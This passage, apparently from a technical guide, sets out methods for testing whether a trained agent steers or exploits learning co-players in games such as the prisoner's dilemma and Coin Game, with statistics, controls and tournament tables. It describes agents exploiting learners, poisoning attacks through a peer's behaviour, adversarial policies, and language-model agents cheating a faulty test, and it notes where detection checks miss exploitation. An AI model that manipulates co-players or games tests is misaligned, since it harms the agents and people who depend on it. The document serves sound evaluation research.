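A large positive value doesn't prove that the agent steered the learner. Suppose a learner starts by always defecting, the payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1, and the reference agent plays tit-for-tat. The live learner's payoff climbs from 1 to 3 with tit-for-tat but stays at 1 with an agent that always defects. Frozen copies of the learner earn 1 with either partner in the long run, so the whole loss of 2 depends on learning, even though the defector has only failed to offer the learner anything better. The tester can spot this by comparing the two arms that contain the evaluated agent. In the invented example, learning lowered the co-player's payoff from 1.9 to 1.2, which is more worrying than a payoff that stays where it began.

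If the evaluated agent adapts, the frozen arms must last as long as the live ones, because the agent may need many episodes to learn to exploit even a fixed partner.

The arms must also match in everything except the partner and whether the co-player learns. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment with an unintended second difference. Language-model agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated to pass it, compared with 33% of those in teams in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. The researchers traced the gap to the instructions, which told only the teams that any code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given the same rule, 30 of 68 cheated.

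Lee and colleagues also give a good reason to include the reference arms. They tested whether a shaping method called Reciprocator makes a naive learner take more coins of its own colour in the Coin Game. The learner did so 62% of the time, well above their threshold of 52%. But when they paired two naive learners without Reciprocator, one of the two runs also passed the threshold, at 53%, so they marked the check as uninformative.

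### One training run is one observation

Suppose the tester in the invented example runs 20 trials in each arm, and the learner's average payoff has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the trials in an arm. The standard error of the 0.8 is then

$$0.5\sqrt{\tfrac1{20}+\tfrac1{20}}\approx 0.16$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 1.12. The evidence for a loss is strong, but the loss could be half a point or a full point. The 0.7 draws on all four arms, so it is less certain. Its standard error is 0.22 and its interval runs from 0.25 to 1.15.

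These intervals treat the arms as independent. Because every arm uses the same starting policies, the tester can instead subtract the payoffs pair by pair and compute the interval from the 20 differences. If the paired payoffs have a correlation of 0.5, the interval around 0.8 narrows to between 0.57 and 1.03. It may narrow less in practice, since two copies of a learner diverge once they have different partners.

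The most common way to get a falsely precise answer is to count matches instead of trials. Suppose the tester plays 100 matches with each trained learner and counts 2,000 observations per arm. If matches with the same learner turn out much alike, the standard deviation is still about 0.5, and the interval appears to run from 0.77 to 0.83. But the tester has trained only 20 learners with each partner, and playing more matches with them doesn't show how another learner would turn out.

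Successive episodes of one trial are not independent, because each policy develops from the one before. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper on training language models, takes 748 measurements during one training run and treats them as a description of that run, not as independent observations. To compare two methods, it uses pairs of runs with matching seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

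What counts as a run depends on the claim being tested. Lee and colleagues make claims about a method, so they trained DUOS five times and played 128 trials with each version against each opponent. They based their confidence intervals on the five versions, not on the 640 trials. A tester with one finished agent can count each trial with a fresh learner as a run, but the result applies only to that agent. If the agent remembers earlier co-players, those trials aren't independent, so the tester needs several separate sequences of trials, each starting with the agent's memory as it was on release.

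With a standard deviation of 0.5, 20 runs per arm will detect a true loss of 0.45 about four times in five. Detecting a loss of 0.2 as reliably takes about 100 runs per arm. With only five runs per arm, the interval for the estimated loss of 0.8 would run from 0.07 to 1.53.

The standard deviation should come from a pilot in the same game, because variation between runs can differ from game to game. When Lee and colleagues retrained M-FOS on Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, it scored −0.476 and −0.474 per round in two runs. In three runs on their version of the Coin Game, its total scores were 114, 105 and 76.

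### Poisoning a learner through a peer's behaviour

Computer security research offers direct evidence that a partner can choose what a learner learns. In a *poisoning attack*, an attacker interferes with an agent's training so that the agent learns a policy the attacker chose, the *target policy*. Most such attacks alter the agent's rewards or its environment. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks that change only the behaviour of another agent, the victim's peer.

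The peer has a default policy π₁⁰, and the attacker looks for a replacement π₁ that departs from it as little as possible while making the target policy π₂† the victim's best choice:

$$\min_{\pi_1}\ \text{Cost}(\pi_1,\pi_1^0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2^\dagger)\ \ge\ u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)+\varepsilon$$

Here u₂ is the victim's payoff, and the condition must hold for every π₂ that acts differently from the target in situations the victim reaches. The margin ε allows for a victim that learns a policy slightly worse than the best one. The peer keeps the policy π₁ throughout the victim's training, so it doesn't need to be able to respond to the victim's progress.

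Mohammadi and colleagues give a small example. The peer plays a or b. The victim earns 1 for matching it, 0 for a mismatch and a fixed amount r for sitting out. By default the peer always plays a, so the victim learns to play a and earns 1. If r is 0.6, an attacker can make the victim sit out by having the peer choose between a and b at random. Playing either a or b then earns the victim 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sitting out. If r were below 0.5, no behaviour by the peer could make the victim sit out, because at least one of a and b would always earn 0.5 or more on average.

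The four arms give an instructive result in this game, with the default peer as the reference.

| Co-player | With the random peer | With the default peer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live learner, after learning | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Frozen copy that always plays a | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The part of the harm that depends on learning is −0.1, because the learner reduces its loss by sitting out. Learning appears only to protect the learner during the trial, but it also leaves the learner with a habit of sitting out that it would never have picked up from the default peer.

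Attacks of this kind aren't always possible. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a peer can force a given target policy is NP-hard, whereas an attacker who can change rewards without limit can always succeed.

One of the two methods tested for finding the peer's policy searches in small steps and needs a full model of the environment. It was tried in a navigation task with nine states and in a warehouse task where the victim buys stock and the peer controls demand. It found policies closer to the peer's default than simpler methods did. Forcing the target became harder when the victim computed its best response less exactly, and when the peer followed the attacker's policy only part of the time.

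The second method alternates between training a neural network for the peer and training one for a stand-in victim. Its main tests were two "push" games, in which the victim gets more reward the closer it gets to a goal and the attacker wants it to stop short. The peer can block the victim's way in the one-dimensional version, while in the two-dimensional version the victim is penalized for coming near the peer. When the attack's success was weighted heavily enough, victims trained beside these peers ended up closer to the target policy than victims trained beside random or scripted ones. In the navigation task, the method did no better than the alternatives.

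For each setting of the push games, the researchers trained five peers, then trained five new victims alongside each peer. Because the 25 victims share only five peers, a confidence interval that treats them as 25 independent results will probably be too narrow for a claim about the method.

The experiments measure how close the victim comes to the target policy and how far the peer departs from its default. Neither measurement shows whether the victim was harmed, and the target policy could be good for the victim. A tester who borrows the design should also measure the victim's payoffs and train a second set of victims with the default peer for comparison. The attacker also needs to know the victim's rewards or have a simulation that supplies them, and an ordinary deployed agent may have neither.

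### Moving the learner to new partners

In the matching game, the learner that sits out earns 0.6 when it moves to a peer that always plays action a, while a learner trained with the default peer earns 1. The harm continues after the partner that caused it is gone. It will last indefinitely if the learner has stopped trying other actions, because it will never learn that action a now gives a higher reward.

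A follow-up phase looks for losses like this:

1. Copy the final policy of each learner trained with the evaluated agent, and of each learner trained with the reference agent. Include everything else that affects learning, such as an optimiser's stored averages.
2. Pair both copies with the same new partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat, a permanent defector and a fresh naive learner make a reasonable set.
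3. Play some matches with learning switched off, to measure the damage on arrival.
4. Switch learning back on and count the episodes until the two copies earn about the same.

For each new partner, the lasting harm is the payoff of the learner trained with the reference agent minus the payoff of the learner trained with the evaluated agent.

Studies of attacks on trained agents already include a version of this phase. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents on neither side of a StarCraft II battle to make one team lose by interfering with it. They then retrained that team beside three of these agents, whose policies stayed fixed. The team's win rate rose from 0% to 80% with the three agents present but fell from 95% to 35% without them.

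*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) found something similar with simulated robots. In one game a runner has to get past a blocker, and an adversarial blocker beat the runner 86% of the time without standing up. Further training against this adversary protected the runner from it, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal opponent.

In both studies, the researchers trained with a fixed adversary as a defence, and neither adversary's objective was to cause lasting damage. Peng and colleagues also compare the team only with its earlier self, and have no control team that retrained for as long without the adversaries. Their retraining never stabilised, so some of the fall from 95% may have come from the extra training rather than the adversaries.

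The proposed addition, matching each learner with a reference-trained one, deals with this problem and another. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) warns that agents can do badly with a new partner simply because it is unfamiliar. The paper's method adds some practice with the later partners during training. A tester shouldn't copy this, because the practice might repair the damage before anyone measures it. The reference-trained learner faces the same new partners, so the comparison already accounts for their unfamiliarity.

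### How long a trial should last

A trial that is too short can miss shaping. In its developers' experiments, Reciprocator's influence on its co-player appears after about 25 episodes. Lee and colleagues' Coin Game trials last only 16 episodes, so they warn readers about Reciprocator's result. In their prisoner's dilemma tournament, an earlier version of DUOS came third when trials lasted 10 matches and first when they lasted 50.

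The amount of play between updates also matters. Al-Shedivat and colleagues varied it in their sumo contests. Robots that had learned in advance how to adapt did best with three episodes per round, but with more than 50, robots that continued ordinary training could also learn to compete with opponents they had never met. A report should therefore give the rounds per episode, the number of games played in parallel, the episodes per trial and the updates per episode. Even "one update" can involve a lot of learning. The naive learner in Lee and colleagues' Coin Game plays 512 games at once and goes through the data 80 times before the next episode.

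To choose the length of the trial, the tester can first run the learner with the reference agent and count the updates until the learner's payoff levels off. The trial should last several times that long, and at least as long as the learner and the tested agent are likely to stay together in use. If the tester publishes the loss for every episode, readers can see when it begins.

An agent may learn to time its exploitation for the trial length it trained on, so the first 50 episodes of a long trial may differ from a 50-episode trial. A shaper can also be less effective in a format it wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues trained Shaper, the single-network method of Khan and colleagues, on trials of 100 episodes with 100 rounds each. It earned 3.63 per round in that format and 2.67 in trials of 50 episodes with 20 rounds each. If the developer discloses the training format, the tester should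 run that format too.

### Groups of three or more

An agent can try to shape several learners at once. In their climate simulation, Duque and colleagues use a formula that adds up a shaping term for every co-player. But the learners also respond to one another, which can weaken or redirect the agent's influence.

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended Shaper to groups of three to five players in *Leading the Pack*. They placed one Shaper agent among naive learners in four games and repeated each experiment with five seeds. Each trial lasted 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds. Shaper exploited its co-players in every three-player game. In larger groups its success varied, and it had the most trouble in games where players benefit from cooperating only if a majority cooperates.

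Difficulty doesn't always rise with group size, however. In one of the games, each player can pay 3 towards a shared resource, and everyone receives 5 if at least three players pay. That threshold is the same in the four-player and five-player versions, so players who choose at random reach it 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% in a group of five. It is safest to test at the group size expected in use.

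The number of Shaper agents matters too. In Snowdrift, where one player has to clear a shared road, adding Shaper agents raised the group's total payoff while a naive learner did the clearing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were Shaper agents. It fell when they were the majority, because they exploited the remaining learners too heavily. If people are likely to deploy many copies of the evaluated agent together, the tester needs a test arm with several copies.

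Souly and colleagues compare group totals with those of all-naive groups, and Shaper's score with its co-players' scores. To measure harm, a tester would instead compare what the same learners earn when the evaluated agent fills one seat and when the reference agent fills it. The tester should report both the average loss per co-player and the total loss. In Souly and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player that switches to defection gains 1 and lowers each co-player's score by 2, so the total loss is 4 in a group of three and 8 in a group of five, while the average stays at 2.

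When five learners share a game, the tester should average their results and count the group as one observation, because one learner's early defection can change what all the others learn.

### Cost and stopping rules

Four arms with 20 runs each make 80 trials. In small games, this takes very little compute compared with training a shaper. To reproduce M-FOS for the matrix games, Lee and colleagues used 1,024 training updates with 4,096 trials in each, or about 4.2 million trials. The test needs substantial compute when the learner is a large neural network, or when each trial lasts 100,000 rounds, as in Souly and colleagues' work.

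The easiest way to reduce the number of trials is to run fewer in the frozen arms. Payoffs there vary only with the starting policies, chance moves and any adaptation by the evaluated agent, so they often vary less than payoffs in the live arms. If their standard deviation in the invented example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, five trials in each frozen arm would be enough for the 0.7 to have a standard error of 0.17. The test would then need 50 trials instead of 80.

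All arms should run for the same fixed number of episodes. Souly and colleagues trained until convergence, which suits a study of where learning ends up, but a learner beside a shaper may never converge. In matching pennies, for example, the shaper profits by keeping the learner's policy changing. The learner may also settle into cooperation for a while before the exploitation begins, so a trial that stopped once payoffs were stable would end too early.

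The tester also needs a rule for the number of runs, and the simplest is to fix it in advance and analyse the results once. If the tester instead checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% when the evaluated agent does no harm.

If runs take a lot of compute, a *sequential test* lets the tester check the results repeatedly by requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) uses such a test to decide whether a new version of a self-improving machine-control policy is really better. Among 76 pairs of policies whose true difference was known, the test accepted 11 of the 12 real gains and none of the other 64 pairs. In the study's main runs, it needed 47% of the data that a full evaluation would have needed. An ordinary fixed-size analysis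 needed even less when the researchers set the budget in advance, so a sequential test is worth its extra complexity only if the tester might stop early.

*AdaStop* (2023) suits a co-training test better because it counts whole training runs. It adds runs in groups until it can rank the agents at a chosen level of confidence, and free software is available for it. A tester could use it to rank partners by the learner's payoff beside each one. *AdaStop* handles only one task at a time, so a tester with five learners and several games would still have to correct for the number of comparisons.

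## Working out what caused the loss

A co-training test can show that a learner lost out when trained with the evaluated agent without showing why. The agent may have steered the learner, or the loss may reflect ordinary competition, such as playing against a permanent defector. The learner may do badly with any partner, or a fault in the test may have stopped it from learning. The four-arm design shows how much of the loss depends on learning, but that part can arise either because the agent steered the learner or because the learner never had a chance to learn.

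### What memory does for a shaper

Khan and colleagues tested how much a shaper depends on remembering earlier episodes. They trained Shaper, M-FOS and a third method against naive learners, then froze the trained networks and paired each with 20 new learners. The third method, from *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), produces a fixed policy that remembers at most the last round. The table gives average payoffs per round. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

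| Evaluated agent | Prisoner's dilemma: agent | Prisoner's dilemma: learner | Matching pennies: agent | Matching pennies: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Another naive learner | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

To keep winning at matching pennies, an agent has to change its play as the learner changes, and a fixed policy can't.

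The 0.9 and the 0.0 come from different methods with different networks, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of Shaper's memory alone. For a direct comparison, Khan and colleagues trained a version of Shaper whose memory they cleared after every episode. When an episode of matching pennies lasted two rounds, normal Shaper won 0.5 per round and the cleared version won nothing. When an episode lasted 100 rounds, both won 0.5 per round, because a long episode gives the agent time to work out the learner's current habits from scratch and exploit them.

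If a loss disappears when the tester clears the agent's memory, the agent was probably using what it remembered about the learner. If the loss remains, the agent may still be steering the learner, so the tester should repeat the check with the shortest episodes the game allows.

Testers usually can't retrain a finished agent, but they can reset its memory before each episode. The agent then plays every episode as if it were the first of a trial, so a shaper that begins generously will stay generous.

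Khan and colleagues also tried stopping the learner's updates after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. Shaper then exploited learners that had stopped at a cooperative policy and defected against those that had stopped at defection. It averaged −0.8 per round, while an agent without cross-episode memory kept its old strategy and averaged −1.25. A tester can run the same experiment. If the agent's behaviour changes soon after the learner stops learning, the agent was keeping track of the learner.

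### When a practised agent prevents learning

Khan and colleagues found a fault in the Coin Game. A practised agent could collect every coin before a newly started learner reached any, which left the learner with almost no rewards to learn from. This can look like successful shaping, even though the agent had only played well.

They recommend checking that a new learner can learn beside a *pre-trained naive learner*, an ordinary agent that has already finished training. To judge this, they compared how many coins the new learner picked up with how many a learner trained beside a stationary agent picked up. They repeated the check with two scripted agents. Learners failed in the original version of the game but succeeded once each agent saw the grid with itself at the centre.

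The pre-trained agent is also a good control, because it is as practised as a shaper but was never trained to shape. A naive learner averaged 0.26 points per episode with another beginner, −0.3 with the pre-trained agent, and −3.35 with Shaper. On these figures, facing a practised opponent explains about 0.56 of the 3.61 points that the learner lost by playing with Shaper instead of another beginner.

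When Khan and colleagues extended the trial to 5,000 episodes, the learner earned 0.26 playing with the pre-trained agent, almost as much as the 0.31 it earned with another beginner. With Shaper, its earnings fell further, to −4.84. A longer test can therefore help show whether a learner's losses come from a slow start or from steering by its co-player.

The 0.56 is only a rough figure. For the learner beside the pre-trained agent, the study reports a mean of −0.3, a standard deviation of 0.47 and a median of 1.48. A median can't be more than one standard deviation from the mean, so these figures can't all describe the same runs.

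### Replaying the agent's moves

Another possible check is to record every move the agent makes in a trial and replay those moves against a new learner. The replayed moves don't depend on what the new learner does. The new learner needs its own random draws, because with the same starting policy and the same draws it would repeat the original trial.

The table below shows the results that this check and memory removal would give for four simple agents. The payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1. The learner starts by always defecting and adjusts its overall rate of cooperation with a step size of 0.1. The numbers are the learner's average payoffs per round over 100 long episodes.

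| Evaluated agent | Normal test | Memory cleared between episodes | Moves replayed to a new learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extortioner with a factor of 3 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 3.40 |
| Tit-for-tat for 80 episodes, then always defects | 2.50 | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| Tit-for-tat throughout | 2.96 | 2.96 | 4.90 |

The permanent defector gives the same result every time because it never responds to the other player's moves. Clearing the extortioner's memory makes no difference, because its policy uses only the last round, but replaying the extortioner's recorded moves removes the loss. Those moves don't reward the new learner for cooperating, so it keeps defecting and gains whenever the recording cooperates. The third agent uses its memory to decide when to switch, so clearing that memory leaves it playing tit-for-tat for the whole trial.

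The new learner also gains when the tester replays tit-for-tat, which is the reference agent here and causes no loss. So a higher payoff in the replay shows that the agent's responses affected the learner, but not that they harmed it.

If a learner loses as much to a recording of its co-player's moves as to the co-player itself, the co-player may still have steered it. In Deng and colleagues' game, the optimizer exploited the learner by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. This schedule didn't depend on the learner's moves, so a recording of it would work just as well.

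Replaying the agent's recorded moves makes little sense in a grid game, because the coins will soon appear in different places and the agent will walk towards empty squares. Instead, the tester can start each episode by reloading the memory the agent had at that point in the original trial. The agent can then react normally within the episode but can't adjust to the new learner's progress between episodes.

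### Giving an ordinary agent the same information

Shapers often have more information than the learners they play, such as a memory of the whole trial. To test whether this extra information alone could cause the loss, the tester can train a control agent with the same network, inputs and memory as the evaluated agent, but reward it only for the current episode. If the learner loses as much to the control, shaping may not be the cause. If it loses only to the evaluated agent, the cause is probably that the agent was trained to profit from later episodes.

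Meulemans and colleagues come close to this comparison by training the same long-memory network with several learning rules. With their own rule, the network learned to hold back from defecting early in a trial and exploit naive learners towards the end. With M-FOS's rule, it defected from the start and earned less. M-FOS's rule is also meant to produce shapers, so this isn't a pure control, but it shows that the memory and the inputs weren't enough to produce the first strategy. Garcia Segura and colleagues ran a partial version of the control with language models and traced its one apparent effect to the players' starting policies.

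The control agent may also learn to steer its co-player. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to extort a co-player that adapted within the episode, so rewarding the control only for the current episode wouldn't prevent this. Extra information can also change behaviour in other ways. In the same paper, pairs of agents that otherwise learned to cooperate ended in mutual defection when they were told who they were facing.

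### False alarms

Economists have a similar problem with pricing algorithms, which sometimes settle on high prices without being told to collude. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) reports that this can happen even in markets where collusion is impossible by design, so high prices alone can't prove that the algorithms have learned to collude.

A tester can also run the agent in a setting where the suspected behaviour can't work. For example, an agent can't steer a co-player whose recorded moves are being replayed. If the agent is still generous at first and exploitative later, as it was with the live learner, that pattern is only weak evidence of steering.

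Apparent punishment can be misleading too. Many researchers infer collusion when one seller cuts its price and a period of low prices follows, because the other seller seems to be punishing the cut. But Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars, so the algorithms may be reacting badly to any change. A tester who suspects that an agent punishes defection should also make the co-player unexpectedly cooperative for an episode. If the agent responds as harshly as it does to defection, it isn't teaching the co-player to cooperate.

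### Missed cases

Steering often leaves the agent worse off at first, so a short trial can miss it completely. If the test of the third agent in the table had ended after 80 episodes, the learner would have earned exactly what it earns with tit-for-tat, and the later loss would not have appeared even with hundreds of learners.

A test that removes an agent's memory misses agents that steer learners with a fixed policy. Balaguer and colleagues trained one such agent over 50 learner updates at a time, so it had already learned how to influence a learner before the test began. In the prisoner's dilemma, it led naive learners out of mutual defection without remembering anything from earlier episodes.

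The game itself can also store the information the tester has tried to remove. In the Coin Game, the learner did worse against Good Shepherd than against Shaper, scoring −4.17 per episode. Khan and colleagues explain that positions on the grid often reveal what has just happened. For example, if both agents and a coin are on one square, the agents have probably just raced for the same coin, so one of them has defected.

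Checking an agent's inputs has a similar weakness. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that a pricing algorithm can keep prices high without using its rival's past prices. The algorithm lowers its own price after departing from the high price, in effect punishing itself. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that high prices can also persist without punishment, so a test for punishment will miss these cases.

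Finally, the learner may be unlike any the agent trained against. Khan and colleagues trained Shaper only against naive learners. Willi (2026), in *Intelligent Interaction at Scale*, notes that Shaper needs co-players that learn in much the same way as those it trained with. An agent that does no harm to an unfamiliar learner may still harm a familiar one. The tester should ask the developer which learners the agent trained against and include at least one of them in the test.

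### Does intent matter?

Intent does not change the size of the loss. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes a similar argument about pricing, that the harm to consumers comes from high prices and not from the algorithm that produced them.

The law may treat intent differently, since proving a violation of US antitrust law often requires some evidence of intentional coordination, according to *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024). The paper studies competing sellers whose algorithms learn only from their own prices and profits. Two sellers that use the same deterministic algorithm in identical circumstances always end up colluding in effect, but with a broad class of randomized algorithms they never do in the long run. The outcome depends on a technical choice that a seller could make without thinking about collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026)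 describes a continuing debate over who should be liable when no human intended to collude.

Deliberate steering can also be good for the learner. In one of Khan and colleagues' grid games, players collect Cooperate and Defect coins, and their mix of coins decides how they play the prisoner's dilemma when they meet. Early in a trial, Shaper took almost all the coins, especially the Defect ones. Taking coins had stopped learners from learning in the Coin Game, but here it left the learner with Cooperate coins. The learner began to earn rewards for cooperating, which taught it to cooperate. It ended up with 21.49 points per episode, compared with 5.56 for a pair of naive learners.

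Balaguer and colleagues set out to help the other players. They trained a rule for dividing a shared fund to raise the players' total welfare, then tested it and several standard rules on 236 groups of people. The trained rule produced the highest welfare, although the researchers discarded 39% of the responses because people dropped out.

A tester should therefore report the loss whether or not anyone intended it, and report the evidence about its cause separately. The right remedy still depends on the cause. Clearing the agent's memory may stop a shaper that tracks its co-player, but it won't stop a fixed extortioner, and a beginner facing a practised opponent may only need more time. If a regulator or court needs evidence of intent, the developer's training records are more useful than the payoffs, because they show whether the developer rewarded the agent for what happened after its co-players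 had learned, and whether anyone measured what those co-players lost.

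## Building a game whose strategies are learning algorithms

A co-training test measures what one evaluated agent does to one learner. Once deployed, the agent may meet many kinds of learner, and owners may replace a learner that does badly. A tester can study this as a game in which each player's only move is to choose a learning algorithm. The chosen algorithms then play and learn together, and each player's payoff is what its algorithm earns.

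### Estimating the payoff table

The tester has to estimate these payoffs by simulation because they can't be read off the rules. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, call a payoff table estimated from simulated play an *empirical game*. In their survey's example, three bidders compete in a series of auctions, and each offers 30%, 50% or 70% of the value the next item would add for that bidder. That makes 27 combinations, but the bidders are interchangeable, so ten line-ups are enough to fill the table. In the table estimated from 10,000 simulations of each line-up, the only equilibrium without random choices is for all three to bid 30%.

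The result covers only the three simulated strategies, and adding a fourth could overturn it. Comparisons of learning algorithms have the same problem. In Lee and colleagues' tournament of Chicken, two drivers who both swerve get 3 each, and two who crash get 0 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Their agent DUOS came first with 1.81 per round when the tournament excluded Shaper, and third with 1.52 when Shaper was included.

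The table also grows quickly with the number of seats. Four algorithms make 10 different pairs but 56 different groups of five.

### Li and Wellman's five steps

A training algorithm can produce very different policies from one run to the next, so one run per algorithm gives an unreliable table. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this as follows:

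1. Train each algorithm several times, with a different random seed each time.
2. For each algorithm, draw the same number of seeds at random from those used, allowing repeats. Treat the algorithm as a player that picks one of the drawn policies at random.
3. Fill in the payoff table for every pair of algorithms.
4. Calculate the statistics of interest from the table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and report how much the statistics vary.

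The repeated drawing is a *bootstrap*, which uses the runs a researcher already has to estimate how much the results would change if the researcher repeated all the training.

Li and Wellman applied this to 17 algorithms in a negotiation game. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of goods. They value the individual goods differently, but the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. If they never agree, both get nothing. The researchers used ten seeds per algorithm, played every pair of saved policies 20,000 times, and built a million payoff tables by resampling.

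One of their statistics is the *uniform score*, an algorithm's average payoff when every algorithm is equally likely to be its opponent. Another is *regret at equilibrium*. If σ* is an equilibrium mix of algorithms and u(j, σ*) is the payoff of algorithm j against an opponent drawn from that mix, then

$$\text{regret}(j)=u(\sigma^*,\sigma^*)-u(j,\sigma^*)$$

It measures how much a player gives up by using j when everyone else follows the equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, Li and Wellman use the one that spreads probability most evenly across strategies, a convention called Nash averaging.

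The two statistics can rank the same algorithm differently. In one version of the negotiation game, the G-Search-IDPPO algorithm came third on uniform score and eighth on regret. Li and Wellman explain that success against weak strategies can distort the uniform score.

Neither number includes what the opponent earned, but a third statistic, the product of the two players' payoffs, does. In the same version of the game, a scripted negotiator called Tough never accepts an offer and always asks for a split that is best for itself. Its product against the equilibrium mix was 6.6, compared with about 44 for the leading algorithms. Together with its regret of 1.80, this implies that Tough earned about 4.8 points and its partner about 1.4. The partner could have expected about 6.6 points against an equilibrium opponent. Step 4 works with any statistic that can be calculated from the payoff table,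 so a tester can calculate harm there too.

### Letting both sides learn in every cell

The strategies in Li and Wellman's game are policies that are fixed before they play each other. A naive learner entered in this game would play the policy it had already learned, and no opponent could steer its learning any further. To measure harm to learners, the tester has to fill each cell of the payoff table with results from co-training runs in which both algorithms update as they would in use.

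Live learning takes much more compute. With saved policies, at most 170 training runs (17 algorithms with ten seeds each) are enough to fill every cell. With live learning, each of the 153 possible pairs needs its own runs, or 1,530 runs at ten per pair, and any shaper must also be trained beforehand. The bootstrap also changes, because the tester has to resample whole co-training runs. If a shaper has several trained versions, the tester should first resample the versions and then the runs within each.

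A tester who suspects a single agent needs to fill in only part of the table. Measuring that agent's harm against the own-copy baseline takes two cells for each other learner, one where it plays the agent and one where it plays a copy of itself. With four algorithms that is six of the 10 pairs, and with 17 it is 32 of the 153.

Researchers have filled such tables before by letting algorithms learn as they play each other. In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014) ran 11 algorithms against each other in 600 two-player games, with payoffs rescaled from 0 to 1. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and only the last 10,000 counted. Most of the earlier experiments they list compared only a few algorithms, often on a handful of games.

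Zawadzki and colleagues then treated the choice of algorithm as a game and resampled the results 10,000 times. In 90.2% of the resampled games, the equilibrium without random choices was for both players to use Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. In the rest, one player used Q-learning and the other used "determined", an algorithm that doesn't learn. It finds the equilibrium of the underlying game that gives it the highest payoff, plays its part in that equilibrium forever, and relies on the other player to adapt. A non-learning algorithm can therefore be a best reply to a learning algorithm.

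The study reports what each algorithm earned with every other, which is much of the data a harm table needs. But it discards the first 90% of each match, including any losses a learner suffers while still learning. The own-copy baseline would also be a poor choice here, because most of the algorithms earned less with a copy of themselves than with other partners, so the average partner would appear to help them. Q-learning was an exception and earned more with its copy.

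The more recent *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) makes the speed of learning part of the strategy. Two sellers set prices repeatedly, and each strategy combines a type of pre-trained starting policy with a rule for updating it during play. Both sellers keep adapting while the payoffs for a pair of strategies are measured. The main Q-learning results cover 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

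Luo and colleagues found that the equilibrium depends on how long the sellers play. When they played for 3,000 rounds, it shifted towards starting policies that were hard to exploit from the outset, because there was less time to adapt. A table of learning algorithms therefore applies to only one trial length, and a tester should build it for the length expected in use.

Collusion in their game also harms customers, who are not players. When both sellers collude, both earn more and customers pay higher prices, so a harm table built from the sellers' payoffs would show a benefit.

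### The M-FOS tournament as a game

Lu and colleagues ran a small tournament of this kind for M-FOS, their method for steering a co-player over many updates. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Each entry below is the row algorithm's average payoff per round when it trains with the column algorithm. M-MAML is a naive learner with a trained starting policy.

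| Algorithm | With naive learner | With LOLA | With M-MAML | With M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.52 | −1.28 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.09 | −1.04 | −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −1.25 | −1.15 | −1.17 | −1.86 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −0.73 | −0.67 | −1.01 |

M-FOS has the highest payoff in every column, so it is the best choice whatever the other player picks. The only equilibrium is for both players to use M-FOS and earn −1.01 each, almost the payoff for full cooperation.

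Regret at equilibrium is 0 for M-FOS, 0.85 for M-MAML, 1.08 for LOLA and 1.13 for the naive learner. In this ranking, M-FOS looks like a winning algorithm whose users cooperate with each other. LOLA loses heavily when paired with M-FOS, but that loss counts against LOLA, as the result of choosing the wrong algorithm.

To find out which algorithms are harmed, we can subtract each payoff in an algorithm's row from what that algorithm earns when paired with a copy of itself, so that a positive difference is a loss.

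| Learner | Payoff with own copy | Harm from naive learner | Harm from LOLA | Harm from M-MAML | Harm from M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | 0 | −0.46 | −0.70 | 0.16 |
| LOLA | −1.09 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| M-MAML | −1.17 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.69 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −0.50 | −0.28 | −0.34 | 0 |

M-FOS is the only algorithm that harms all three others, and it lowers LOLA's score by a full point per round. LOLA is also a shaper, but by this baseline it harms none of the others.

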